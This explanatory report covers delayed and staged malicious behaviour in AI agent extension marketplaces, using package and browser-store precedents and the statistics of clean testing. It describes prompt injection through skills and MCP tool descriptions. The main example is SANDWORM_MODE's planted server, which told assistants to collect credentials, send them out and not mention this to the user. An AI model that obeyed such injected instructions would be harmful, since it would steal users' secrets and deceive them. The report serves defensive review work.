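# Staged and Delayed Malicious Behavior in Agent Extension Marketplaces

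## Agent extensions, and what makes an attack staged or delayed

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf through software tools, often over many steps. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, lists planning tasks, browsing the web, dealing with third-party services, writing files and running commands among the things agents do. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Most agents come with a few general tools, such as a file reader and a command line, and users add the rest through extensions, which are third-party add-ons that give an agent new instructions, code or tools. People find extensions in marketplaces, which are public registries or catalogues similar to a phone's app store, though often with far less checking.

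Some malicious extensions do nothing wrong when examined. They cause harm only later, for example after an update or when combined with another extension that supplies a missing part. This is a problem for whoever admits, updates and removes extensions in an organisation, because most available checks examine one extension at one moment.

### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared protocol for agents and tools that dates from November 2024. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that connecting M applications to N tools used to take up to M × N separate integrations, whereas now each application and each tool has to support only the protocol. The server may run on the user's machine or on somebody else's. For every tool it offers, it sends a tool description,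 which contains a name, some explanatory text and the format of the input.

A skill is a simpler kind of extension, a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md and often some scripts and reference files. The text file has a short header with the skill's name and a description of when to use it, followed by instructions for the agent in ordinary prose. People can write a skill without knowing how to program. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Li and colleagues count several dozen agent products that have since adopted it.

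A plugin packages skills, MCP server settings and other parts for one-step installation. Every agent product had its own plugin layout until 6 August 2026, when a group of companies published a common one, Agent Plugins 1.0. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) lists AWS, Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel as its partners, with Google joining as a core maintainer the same day. The specification defines a plugin as a folder containing a small identifying file and, optionally, a subfolder of skills and a file that lists MCP servers. For a local server, that file names a program to start. For a remote server, it gives a web address, so a reviewer who has the complete plugin may have only the server's address and not the code it runs.

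The Agent Plugins standard defines how plugins are packaged but very little about trust. Its guidance for makers of agent products leaves marketplaces, updates, permission prompts, trust policy and sandboxing to each maker. The specification requires products to reject package files outside the plugin's own folder, but this does not sandbox a program that the plugin starts. The common format lets authors, including malicious ones, write a plugin once and reach many agents.

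### From author to use

Li and colleagues divide the life of a skill into creation, distribution, deployment and execution, stages that fit other kinds of extension well enough. An author writes the skill and publishes it in a marketplace or code repository. When a user installs it, the agent software gives it authority. The agent later uses it during a task.

ChatGPT Plugins, an early extension system that OpenAI closed in April 2024, put every submission through automated and human checks before listing it. The plugin's code ran on its provider's servers, not on the user's machine. By contrast, the major community marketplaces for skills require no security review, according to Li and colleagues.

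When an author revises a skill, the new version goes through distribution again, while the approval that existing users gave the old version remains in place. Removing a skill from a marketplace also leaves existing copies in place. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the security firm AIR Security found 487 public repositories still carrying one malicious skill kit on 26 November 2026. The original account was already gone, and 413 of the repositories were forks, meaning copies made under other accounts.

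Extension text reaches the model at several moments:

- At start-up, the agent software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's first message.
- When the software connects to an MCP server, it asks for a list of tools, and the tool descriptions join the text that the model has in view.
- When a request comes in, the model compares it with the skill descriptions and opens the full instructions of any skill that seems relevant. The author wrote those descriptions, so the author has a good deal of influence over when the skill gets picked.
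- During the task, the model may open the skill's reference files or run its scripts. It reads the output of a script, but the script's source never enters its view, so it has no chance to object to what the script did along the way.

All this text can steer the model because a model receives instructions and information through the same channel. Database software had a similar problem and solved it by sending the query and the user's data separately, so that data cannot run as a command. Li and colleagues point out that skills have no such separation. The general problem, in which a model follows text from an outside source as if it were an instruction from its user, is called prompt injection. A defender can treat any instruction in a web page as illegitimate, but a skill consists of instructions, so a model told to ignore them could not use the skill. Those instructions also carry the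 same authority as the system prompt. MCP keeps a partial separation because the model calls tools with typed inputs, but the model still reads the tool descriptions as prose. The weakness is structural, but the actual risk depends on the product because models differ in how readily they follow a harmful instruction in a skill.

### Whose permissions an extension uses

An extension usually runs with the user's permissions. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, describes installing a skill as giving the agent an instruction that it carries out with the user's permissions. If the user can open a file of passwords, a script inside the skill generally can too.

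Li and colleagues describe this with two sets. Let *A* be every action the agent can take, including file operations, network connections and starting other programs. Let *D* be the actions that a given skill declares in its description and header. The user decides on the basis of *D* and whatever part of the instructions they have read, but the software then grants all of *A*, including actions the skill never declared. For example, a skill that declares only that it handles PDF files can direct the agent to read the user's mail.

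The approval also carries over into later sessions without the user being asked again, and it covers every kind of action, reversible or not. Most important for what follows, it is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its contents, so anyone who changes the contents inherits the approval.

These facts depend on the product as much as on the format. The same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although users can now turn on file and network isolation there. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, a commentary on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, notes that Codex applies its sandbox to a whole session, so trusted and untrusted plugins running together have identical permissions.

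### How many extensions there are, and how many are malicious

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.6 million skills in the catalogue SkillsMP and over 64,000 on ClawHub. ClawHub is the community marketplace for OpenClaw, a personal agent that people connect to their email, calendars and chat accounts. It has grown very fast. When the security firm Koi audited every skill on it early in 2026, there were 2,857.

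Counts of malicious skills come mostly from firms that sell protection against them. Koi and ESET (2026) published totals from their own scans. Guo and colleagues cite figures from Snyk and Antiy, and *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a count from Acronis.

| Date | Who counted | What they examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
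| Early 2026 | Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 |
| Early 2026 | Snyk, via Guo and colleagues | 3,984 skills on ClawHub | 76 |
| 16 February 2026 | Koi | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 |
| February 2026 | Antiy, via Guo and colleagues | One campaign on ClawHub | 1,184 |
| March to May 2026 | ESET | 900,000 skills from popular repositories | Over 3,000 |
| November 2026 | Acronis, via Pogorelec | OpenClaw skills | Over 575 |

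The figures in the last column are not comparable enough to show a trend. In its first count, Koi classified about 12% of ClawHub's skills as malicious, while Snyk classified about 2% as malicious in the same season. Antiy attributed more skills to a single campaign than Koi found malicious in the whole catalogue. Different rules for what counts as malicious presumably explain some of this, and removals between counts may explain more. ESET's share is about a third of one percent, over a far wider pool. Palmer notes that ESET's malicious total rose from roughly 600 to over 3,000 within the reporting period, which could reflect more uploads, better detection or both. Guo and colleagues found that known samples come from few campaigns, so one busy uploader can change any of these numbers.

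People also cite a much larger figure from a January 2026 academic scan, which found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. Those vulnerabilities are weaknesses rather than proof of malice, since most careless authors mean no harm.

Attackers have certainly listed thousands of malicious skills, but the true share of skills that are malicious is uncertain by more than a factor of ten. None of the totals separates skills that act immediately from skills that act later. If anything, the totals underrepresent the delayed ones, because scans are most likely to miss skills that do nothing malicious while being scanned.

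### ClawHavoc, an attack with no delay

Of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first audit, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, video downloaders, finance tools and automatic updaters. Their professional-looking documentation included a prerequisites section that asked users to install another program first, and that program was malware. On Macs, it belonged to Atomic Stealer, a known malware family that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

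ClawHavoc is a useful contrast because it offered its payload at installation, with no need for a later change or a delay. The malware itself was outside the package, but from the first day the skill's text contained the request to fetch it, so any reviewer could have read that request and investigated it.

Two other skills in the same audit provided a prediction-market search that appeared to work, but they ran a backdoor whenever the user searched. Someone watching the installation closely would have seen nothing wrong. The delay between installation and attack was short, perhaps a matter of minutes, and a test that ran a search would have triggered the backdoor, but longer delays are harder to cover with testing.

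### Five separations

In a delayed attack, the harmful part stays inactive until a trigger activates it. The trigger can be a time, a count, an event or a place. A staged attack spreads its harm over several steps, components or sessions, none of which has to look harmful on its own. Many attacks are both delayed and staged. In either kind, there is a gap between what the reviewer examined and what does the damage. There are five such gaps, and a single attack can use several of them. The available defences differ mainly in which gap they address.

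An extension can start doing harm long after it passes review, even if nothing in it has changed. For example, a calendar skill might work properly for a month and then start copying appointments to a stranger. One standard check, a static scan, reads the extension's files without running them, so it covers the harmful part but may not recognise it. The other, a sandbox run, executes the extension in a closed test environment and records what it does, so it misses the attack if the trigger never occurs during the test.

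An extension can change after it passes review. For example, a note-taking skill could pass review in March, then start reading the user's saved passwords after an April update. Practitioners often call this a rug pull. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published in August 2026, reports a case from the security firm Zenity, which said attackers cloned existing skills and later added credential-stealing code to the copies. One family of these copies reached 1.7 million downloads, though attackers can inflate download counts and not every download means a victim. The obvious remedy is pinning, which fixes an extension to one exact version, usually by a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, so that any alteration can be detected.

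Pinning does not protect against changes to outside content that a package links to. For example, a skill may tell the agent to follow a setup guide on a web page, and the page's owner may rewrite the guide after the review. The skill's files, and hence its fingerprint, stay the same. AIR Security demonstrated this in June 2026 with a harmless test skill, which passed the usual scanners before the firm changed the content behind its link. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill reached 26,000 agents, which is the firm's own figure. Hoppe, who independently traced part of the story through public GitHub records, attributes the weakness to review and execution happening at different times.

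Harm can also depend on a combination of components. For example, one extension reads a customer list to summarise it, and another sends text to an outside address. Each does what it advertises, but together they can leak the list. This kind of data theft is called cross-tool exfiltration. The components can also be in the same package. Guo and colleagues include a class of malicious skill that splits the attack between written instructions and a script, so it works only if the agent follows the instructions and runs the script. A reviewer who checks the instructions and the script separately can pass both.

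Finally, an extension can act in one session and do its damage in a later one. For example, a skill could add a line to the agent's standing instructions on Monday, and the agent could still obey that line on Thursday, after the skill has been deleted. The effect carries over through persistent state, meaning anything that outlasts a session and can affect later ones, such as memory, settings, scheduled jobs, and saved skills. Many agents load files of standing instructions at every start, and Li and colleagues note that a skill able to write to those files can alter behaviour in sessions where nobody uses the skill. Plugins also have a legitimate form of persistent storage. Under the Agent Plugins specification, a plugin that starts a local server gets a data folder whose contents must survive updates. The agent software may delete that folder when the user uninstalls the plugin, but it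 does not have to.

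## What package registries and extension stores have already seen

Agent skills and MCP are only a year or two old, so the record of delayed attacks on them is short. Public code registries are much older, and browsers, code editors, phones and voice assistants also have extension stores. Attackers have used delays and malicious updates in most of these. The older cases give reviewers at least a rough idea of how long a malicious extension can appear harmless, what triggers the attack and who tends to discover it.

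### Packages that waited

A package is a bundle of reusable code, and a package registry is a public catalogue from which programmers' tools download packages. npm is the main registry for JavaScript, PyPI serves Python, and NuGet serves Microsoft's .NET. Most packages depend on other packages, which the tools download automatically, so someone who installs one package may receive dozens more from people they have never heard of.

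In 2018 an attacker used such a dependency to get into Copay, a bitcoin wallet. The way in was event-stream, a package for handling streams of data that 3,931 other packages used and that its author no longer worked on much. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) recounts how a stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to help and received full publishing rights. The rest went as follows:

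- **5 August:** Somebody publishes flatmap-stream, a small package with nothing malicious in it.
- **9 September:** right9ctrl releases event-stream 3.3.6, which depends on flatmap-stream.
- **16 September:** right9ctrl takes the dependency out again in version 4.0.0, but version 3.3.6 remains available.
- **5 October:** A new version of flatmap-stream appears with the attack inside. New installations of event-stream 3.3.6 now fetch it.
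- **29 October:** A developer reports an odd warning from nodemon, a popular tool that relied on event-stream.
- **20 November:** Another developer suspects an attack and says so publicly.
- **26 November:** npm removes the package.

A reviewer who read event-stream 3.3.6 and all its dependencies on the day of release would have found nothing, because the malicious code was not added until 26 days later, on 5 October. Even then, it harmed almost no one who had it. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the harmful part was encrypted and was decrypted only during the build of a release of Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet. In the finished wallet, it stole only from accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Snyk counts 8 million downloads, but that figure is a poor guide to how many people the package could hurt. Copay first said that no public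 release contained the code, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did.

The attack was discovered mostly by luck. The attacker's code used an outdated encryption function, which produced a warning that a developer with no connection to Copay happened to follow up. Snyk thinks the package would otherwise have gone unnoticed for a long time. It took 46 days from the release of the malicious version for anyone to recognize the attack, and another six for the package to be removed, since npm says it was notified on 26 November.

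A trigger can also be a date years away. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages that one account published in 2023 and 2024. Socket, a company that sells package scanning, reported them to NuGet on 5 November 2025. Most of them help programs work with databases, and they work properly until 8 August 2027 or 29 November 2028, depending on the package. After that, each database query has about a one-in-five chance of shutting down the whole program. The malicious code is about 20 lines among thousands that work as advertised. The same account also published three harmless packages, presumably to reassure anyone who looked it up.

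No ordinary test run in 2024 would have reached the trigger dates, but a static scan had a fair chance of finding them because most of the packages contained the date in readable form. Socket found the packages 21 months before the first trigger date. A long delay also gives defenders time, if somebody reads the files. The nine packages had been downloaded 9,488 times by then, and SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* confirms that they were later removed from the registry. Any database package that is still installed has not yet reached its trigger date.

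One of the nine, Sharp7Extend, worked differently. It communicates with industrial controllers, and it caused random crashes immediately. Between 30 and 90 minutes after the program started, about 80% of its write commands also began to fail without an error message. A short acceptance test would have missed these failures.

Pandya argues that victims would take the crashes for random faults. But the same article estimates that a shop making 100 queries a minute would crash in about three seconds, and it would presumably crash again after every restart. Crashes that frequent would look more like an emergency than an intermittent fault. Pandya's stronger point is that by 2027, whoever installed the package may have left, and nobody may remember why it is there.

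### SANDWORM_MODE and the planted MCP server

In February 2026, Socket found 19 npm packages that combined a delay of several days with an attack on AI coding assistants. The campaign is known as SANDWORM_MODE, after a label in its code. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the packages imitated popular tools, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, and still behaved like the libraries they copied.

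The first stage ran when a program loaded the package, and it sent off cryptocurrency keys within seconds. The second stage contained the more conspicuous code, including the part that spread to other packages. It stayed encrypted for another 48 to 96 hours on a developer's machine, but CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) notes that the second stage started immediately on build servers, which test and publish code automatically and often exist only briefly.

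The code likely waits because most malware sandboxes run a sample for only 30 to 120 seconds (Raj, 2026, *SANDWORM_MODE*). CrowdStrike notes that the wait can also prevent an analyst who sees the second stage from tracing it back to the package, because after four days an organisation may no longer have records of the installation.

The second stage also installed an MCP server on the machine and registered it in the settings of whatever assistants it found, such as Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. The server's tool descriptions contained a prompt injection that directed the model to collect login keys and cloud credentials, pass them along in a tool call and not mention this to the user. Marketplace review could not have stopped the server, because no marketplace had listed it. Deleting the npm package would not have removed the server either, because it was in its own folder outside the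 package.

It is less clear how well the attack worked. CrowdStrike says the assistants sent the secrets out through the server, but Raj found that the server only saved them to a local file, and found no code in either stage that collected the file. CrowdStrike also describes a routine that destroys the user's files if both spreading and theft fail, but it was switched off in every sample Raj analysed. SafeDep's *npm SANDWORM_MODE Attack* adds that one package lacked its payload, which suggests the attacker released the campaign too early. There is good evidence that attackers are trying to steal data through assistants in this way, but much weaker evidence that anyone lost data through this server.

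Raj's employer, Endor Labs, says its scanner flagged the packages two to five minutes after publication. The signs Raj lists were easy to spot: a large scrambled payload, code that unpacked and ran it on loading, and several lookalike packages from the same author in a short time. The scanner could detect all of them without the second stage.

CrowdStrike took the opposite approach, trying to recognise the attack by its behaviour on a customer's machine, and had less success. Of the 14 behaviours it investigated, nine gave any usable signal and only two were reliable enough to show customers as alerts. The rest looked like ordinary development work, because coding assistants and build servers also routinely run commands, edit settings and publish packages. Both companies sell the kind of product they were measuring, but CrowdStrike's result is easier to believe because it reflects poorly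 on its own.

### Triggers that depend on somebody else

Some attacks take effect only after the victim does something. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of web development packages. The attackers poisoned a cache of files that the project's build system reuses to save time. The cache lay dormant for eight hours, until a maintainer made a routine change and the release process loaded it. Within six minutes, npm had 84 malicious releases across 42 packages.

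Those releases carried valid provenance, a signed statement of which build process produced a package. The statement was true because TanStack's own process had produced the releases. Checking provenance would have caught a package built on a stranger's computer, but it could not detect tampering with the process itself.

The same attack had a second trigger. A background service checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token, which works like a password, was still valid, and erased the user's home directory if the owner had revoked it. The service shut itself down after 24 hours. Responders usually revoke stolen credentials first, but in this attack they had to find and remove the service before doing so.

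### How long malicious packages last

Conditional triggers were common in malicious packages before anyone wrote malware for coding assistants. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems. A little over half started their attack at installation. About 41% checked some condition before going further, such as whether the program was running in real use or in a test. On average, a package had been available for 209 days before anyone publicly reported it.

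That average is far longer than Endor Labs' two to five minutes, partly because several companies now scan every new npm package automatically. But Endor Labs' figure is the time to an internal flag, while the 209 days run until a public report or removal. The SANDWORM_MODE packages were also easy to recognise, whereas a scanner can't flag a package on its first day if the malicious code arrives in a later update. The 209-day average leaves out every package that nobody had found by 2020, so the true average was probably longer.

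### Browser extensions that turned after years

Browser extensions normally update without the user's approval. This improves security when an update fixes a flaw, but it also lets whoever controls a popular extension change the code that runs in every copy.

Koi Security reported in December 2025 that a group it calls ShadyPanda had turned five Chrome and Edge extensions into backdoors with an update in mid-2024. Three of them dated from 2018 and 2019. One, a cleaning tool called Clean Master, had over 200,000 installations and had earned Google's "Featured" and "Verified" badges. After the update, the extensions fetched new instructions every hour and reported each page the user visited. They switched to harmless behaviour if somebody opened the browser's developer tools.

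Press coverage mostly cited Koi's total of 4.3 million infected users, but the five extensions that turned malicious account for only about 300,000 of these. The other 4 million belong to a separate set on Microsoft's Edge store, from around 2023, which Koi describes as a spyware operation, not as legitimate extensions that turned malicious after years. The Hacker News (2025) adds that only three of the five had a long legitimate history, and that the attackers may have inflated the installation counts. The Edge set was still available when Koi published.

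Even with these corrections, at least three extensions were harmless for five years or more before the malicious update, which then went about 18 months without a public report. Koi blames stores that review extensions on submission but not afterward. Koi sells continuous monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation, but the dates support it.

In a follow-up investigation, Koi found a related extension that waits three days after installation and then acts on only about 10% of page loads. Koi also listed more than 85 "sleepers", extensions that contain no malicious code but that it expects to become malicious. It bases this prediction on their links to the group's web addresses and on what similar extensions have done. A reviewer might reasonably reject an extension on that basis, but the prediction could be wrong, and so could the links. In February 2026, Koi withdrew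 one address from its published list after finding no evidence that it was connected to the group.

### Editor extensions that fetched the harmful part later

GlassWorm is a campaign against programmers who use extensions for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and related editors. It began on Open VSX, an open alternative to Microsoft's extension store. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reports that it compromised seven extensions on 17 October 2025, with more than 10,700 downloads. Veracode's *GlassWorm* reports 35,800 installations, a figure that also covers Microsoft's store. The malicious code consisted of characters that editors display as blank space. It stole developers' credentials and used them to infect more extensions.

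Security companies soon detected this first wave. Koi's software detected unusual behaviour in an extension called CodeJoy, though according to Techzine another company, Wiz, had already alerted Open VSX. Open VSX declared the incident closed on 21 October and introduced a scan at publication. On 6 November, Koi Security (2025) found three more infected extensions, which used the same attack servers and had close to 10,000 downloads between them.

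In 2026 the attackers began to separate the harmful part from the extension that people chose to install. An editor extension can list other extensions for the editor to install with it. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that Socket had found at least 72 more malicious extensions since the end of January, and that some had started out harmless and standalone. A later update added a malicious extension to the list, and the editor fetched it. The method is much the same as in event-stream. A scan of the first version finds no malware, and the update may add only the name of another extension.

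In April, a cluster of 73 copies of legitimate extensions appeared. SC Media reports that some turned malicious in this way or by downloading malware from elsewhere. According to Anti-Abuse's *73 Fake VS Code Extensions on Open VSX Linked to GlassWorm v2*, all 73 had appeared at the beginning of the month, and investigators had confirmed six as malicious and suspected the rest. These attackers waited weeks at most, whereas ShadyPanda waited years. The campaign was still active in October 2026, when Boychenko (2026), in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*, described two malicious colour themes with thousands of installations across Open VSX and Microsoft's store.

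The same channels now distribute agents' own software. On 30 October 2026, Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) reported that a fake release of the Claude Code editor extension had appeared in Cursor's store. Arghire (2026) reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that the extension gathered information about the machine and tried to open a connection that would let an outsider in. Neither account indicates that the extension delayed its malicious activity. An organisation that carefully reviews its skills and MCP servers can still receive malware through the editor where the agent runs.

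### Apps that changed without an update

An extension may be able to change its behavior without an update. *Jekyll on iOS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated this with an iPhone app that passed Apple's review and could then be remotely made to do things the reviewers had never seen it do. Apple's requirement that all code carry an approved signature did not prevent this, because the app's signed code did not change. The researchers attacked only their own devices.

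Voice assistants made such changes much easier. Add-ons for Amazon's Alexa are also called skills, though they have little in common with agent skills. The store holds a description of the add-on and the phrases it responds to, while the program that answers usually runs on a server the developer controls. Amazon can test the answers before it certifies the add-on, but it does not see the program, and the developer can replace the program after certification.

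Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, submitted 234 Alexa add-ons that broke Amazon's content or privacy rules, and got every one certified. The review was therefore weak even for behaviour that was present at the time. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, studied about 90,000 add-ons and confirmed that a developer could change the server's program after approval and have the add-on ask users for information that Amazon had never reviewed. Both groups showed what an attacker could do, but not how many developers had done it.

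### Two attempts to catch extensions that hide

Researchers have tried two different ways of finding malicious browser extensions that behave well under inspection. Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues built Hulk (2014), a system that runs extensions under conditions meant to trigger malicious behavior. Many malicious extensions act only on certain pages, such as a bank's site or a page with an advert. When an extension searched a page for an element, Hulk created that element on the spot and recorded what the extension did with it. Hulk also simulated events, such as visits to a long list of popular sites, to activate code that would otherwise have stayed idle.

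Hulk identified 130 of about 48,000 Chrome extensions as malicious and another 4,712 as suspicious. The suspicious extensions would take a lot of work to review, since many legitimate extensions also rewrite pages or remove security settings. Hulk was good at activating triggers that depend on a page's content, but it had no comparable method for an extension that waits three days. Clean Master had no malicious behaviour yet in 2019, so running it that year could not have revealed any.

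*You've Changed* (Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos, 2020) studied extension updates, using 922,684 versions collected over six years. The system first flagged extensions whose ratings had shifted abnormally, a sign that users had noticed something. It then isolated the code that had made these extensions malicious and searched the whole collection for similar changes in extensions that nobody had complained about. This turned up 143 malicious extensions in 21 groups.

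This approach targets harmful updates directly and gives an extension no credit for years of good behaviour. But it needs a known example, so the first attack of its kind gets through until enough users complain, and users may never complain about an extension that quietly copies their browsing history. It also covers only the contents of the package. In ShadyPanda's case, comparing versions could have revealed a new routine for downloading and running code, which is suspicious in itself, but not what the server would send a month later.

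Security companies now use simpler comparisons of the same kind. Raj recommends comparing a package with both its previous version and the popular package whose name it resembles. Unit 42 describes an attack on Red Hat's npm packages in June 2026 in which one file grew from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes, a change that is noticeable without understanding the code.

### What a reviewer of agent extensions can expect

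| Case | Harmless period | What ended it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream's dependency | 2 months | An update, then a build of one company's app | 46 days after the update |
| NuGet database packages | Until 2027 or 2028 | A date | About 1 to 3 years after publication, before the date |
| SANDWORM_MODE, second stage | 2 to 4 days on developers' machines | Elapsed time | Minutes, according to Endor Labs |
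| ShadyPanda's older extensions | 5 years or more | An update | About 18 months after the update |
| GlassWorm, April 2026 | Weeks at most | An update or an outside download | Weeks at most |

These periods vary too much for any single rule. Waiting a week before installing new versions would have outlasted the delay in SANDWORM_MODE but would not have stopped ShadyPanda. Discovery took about a year or more for the NuGet database packages, whose trigger dates had not yet arrived, and for ShadyPanda's older extensions, which people already trusted when an update added the harmful code. Discovery was fastest when the package was new and its contents looked strange.

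The first public alarm came from developers in the event-stream case and from security companies in the others, never from the store's own review. This is partly because stores seldom publish articles about the bad submissions they reject. Still, a reviewer should not count on the marketplace to announce that something it approved has become malicious.

Agent extensions are too new for a case like ShadyPanda to have occurred. The oldest skills are about fourteen months old, so an attacker who planned to build trust for five years would still be building it. The absence of such cases so far therefore doesn't show that the risk is low.

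Most of these mechanisms also apply to agent extensions. Skills have scripts, plugins start programs, and both can depend on npm or PyPI packages, so everything that has gone wrong in those registries can also go wrong inside an agent extension. Reviewers can compare versions of an extension as they do with packages, and event-stream and GlassWorm show that a review has to include whatever the extension will fetch later.

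The methods that worked best on packages are less useful for instructions in plain language. Endor Labs' scanner caught SANDWORM_MODE because of its size and encryption. One ordinary sentence in a skill can direct an agent to copy a file to the wrong place, with no encryption and no noticeable increase in size. A person who cannot program can read that sentence, unlike the code in flatmap-stream, but they may not recognise it as harmful, since the same sentence might be appropriate in a backup tool.

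An agent extension also works partly through a model, which may not follow the extension's instructions. The NuGet packages will apply their rule on every machine that reaches the date. The instructions in SANDWORM_MODE's planted server needed an assistant to follow them, and one model might do so where another refuses or overlooks them. This makes such attacks less dependable for the attacker. It also makes a clean test harder to interpret, because the extension may be harmless, or the model may not have followed the instructions that time and a different model next month may follow them.

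For remote MCP servers, voice assistants are a better precedent than npm. A registry has the package itself, so Snyk could reconstruct the event-stream attack line by line afterwards, and Pantelaios and colleagues could go back through six years of old versions. The reviewer of a remote server has only its address, the tool descriptions it sent on the day of the review, and its answers to the test questions. The operator can change the program at any time, and afterwards there may be no old version to examine. The risk is also greater than it was with Alexa, because a dishonest voice add-on had to persuade a person to say something private aloud, whereas a remote tool deals with an agent that may already have the user's files open.

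## Why one clean test says little

A clean test covers one version of an extension, used for a few minutes on one test machine alongside whatever else was installed there, but the approval that follows usually isn't limited to those conditions. Staff install later versions on their own laptops, use them for months, and add other extensions that didn't exist during the review. More testing helps with only some of these differences.

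### What repeated clean runs can show

The easiest case for a tester is an extension that misbehaves at random. Suppose each run independently does harm with probability *p*. One run is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of runs that do harm | Chance that 20 runs all look clean | Runs needed to get that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
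| 50% | About 1 in a million | 5 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

After *n* clean runs, a reviewer can work out how large *p*, the chance that an extension does harm in any one run, might still be. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 300 clean runs, an extension could therefore still do harm in about 1% of runs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise call an operation safe because none of their patients has had a complication yet.

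Real tests of extensions are often much shorter. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran 4,287 suspicious-looking skills three to five times each. The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper bound on the attack rate of 45% after five clean runs and 63% after three. A skill that attacks in almost half its runs could therefore plausibly pass all five, even with every assumption in the tester's favour.

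The bound is also based only on the runs. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that prior information is especially valuable when the observed count is zero, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative" about using it. A reviewer usually knows who published the extension, how old the account is, and whether the extension requests access that its purpose doesn't require. After five clean runs, this prior information probably deserves more weight than the runs do.

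### Conditions that the test never meets

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability. Triggers violate this requirement. The NuGet database packages had no chance of crashing in 2024, years before their trigger dates. A thousand clean runs that year would have given an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance of a crash, even though the packages will eventually crash on about one query in five.

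Triggers that depend on the number of uses or on where the extension runs cause the same problem. If harm begins only after many uses, testers can repeat the first few uses on a hundred machines and learn nothing about the later ones. The event-stream attack could activate only in the build of one company's wallet, so any number of tests elsewhere would have come back clean.

A small change to the formula makes this visible. Let *q* be the probability that the test setting meets the trigger condition at all, and let *p* now be the share of harmful runs once it does. The probability of missing the harm is then

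(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)^*n*

More runs shrink only the second term. If *q* is 5%, the tester misses the attack at least 95% of the time, however large *n* is. To reduce the first term, the tester has to change the setting, such as the date, the machine, the account, the length of use or the other extensions present. Twenty runs in different settings are generally more likely to reveal the attack than two hundred identical ones, although they still miss it if none of those settings triggers it.

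Liu and colleagues give some idea of how much a short test misses. They ran each skill for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys. Of the 4,287 skills, 762 did something suspicious, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious. Two researchers then reviewed a sample of 413 unconfirmed skills and judged that 1.9%, about eight skills, were real attacks that needed several sessions to work. Scaled up to all 4,130 unconfirmed skills, that would be roughly 80 missed attacks, about half as many as the study confirmed. The estimate rests on only eight cases, but the number is clearly not negligible.

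In the same sample, 93.2% of the skills contained dormant triggers that had not activated within the 60 seconds. The test therefore did not exercise some part of nearly every skill it failed to confirm as malicious, and the static scan had already flagged these skills as suspicious. A dormant trigger does not prove that a skill is malicious, because ordinary software also contains a lot of code that waits for some condition, such as the presence of a file. Liu and colleagues conclude only that 157 is a lower bound.

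### No checker is right about every program

Even a clever scanner cannot always work out what an extension will do before the extension does it. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs with copies of itself.

A perfect virus checker cannot exist. If one did, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the verdict. The program would spread if the checker called it harmless and do nothing if the checker called it a virus, so the checker would be wrong either way. The same argument works for a program that steals a file instead of spreading. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable, and Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list the detection of trigger-based behavior among them in a review of malware analysis.

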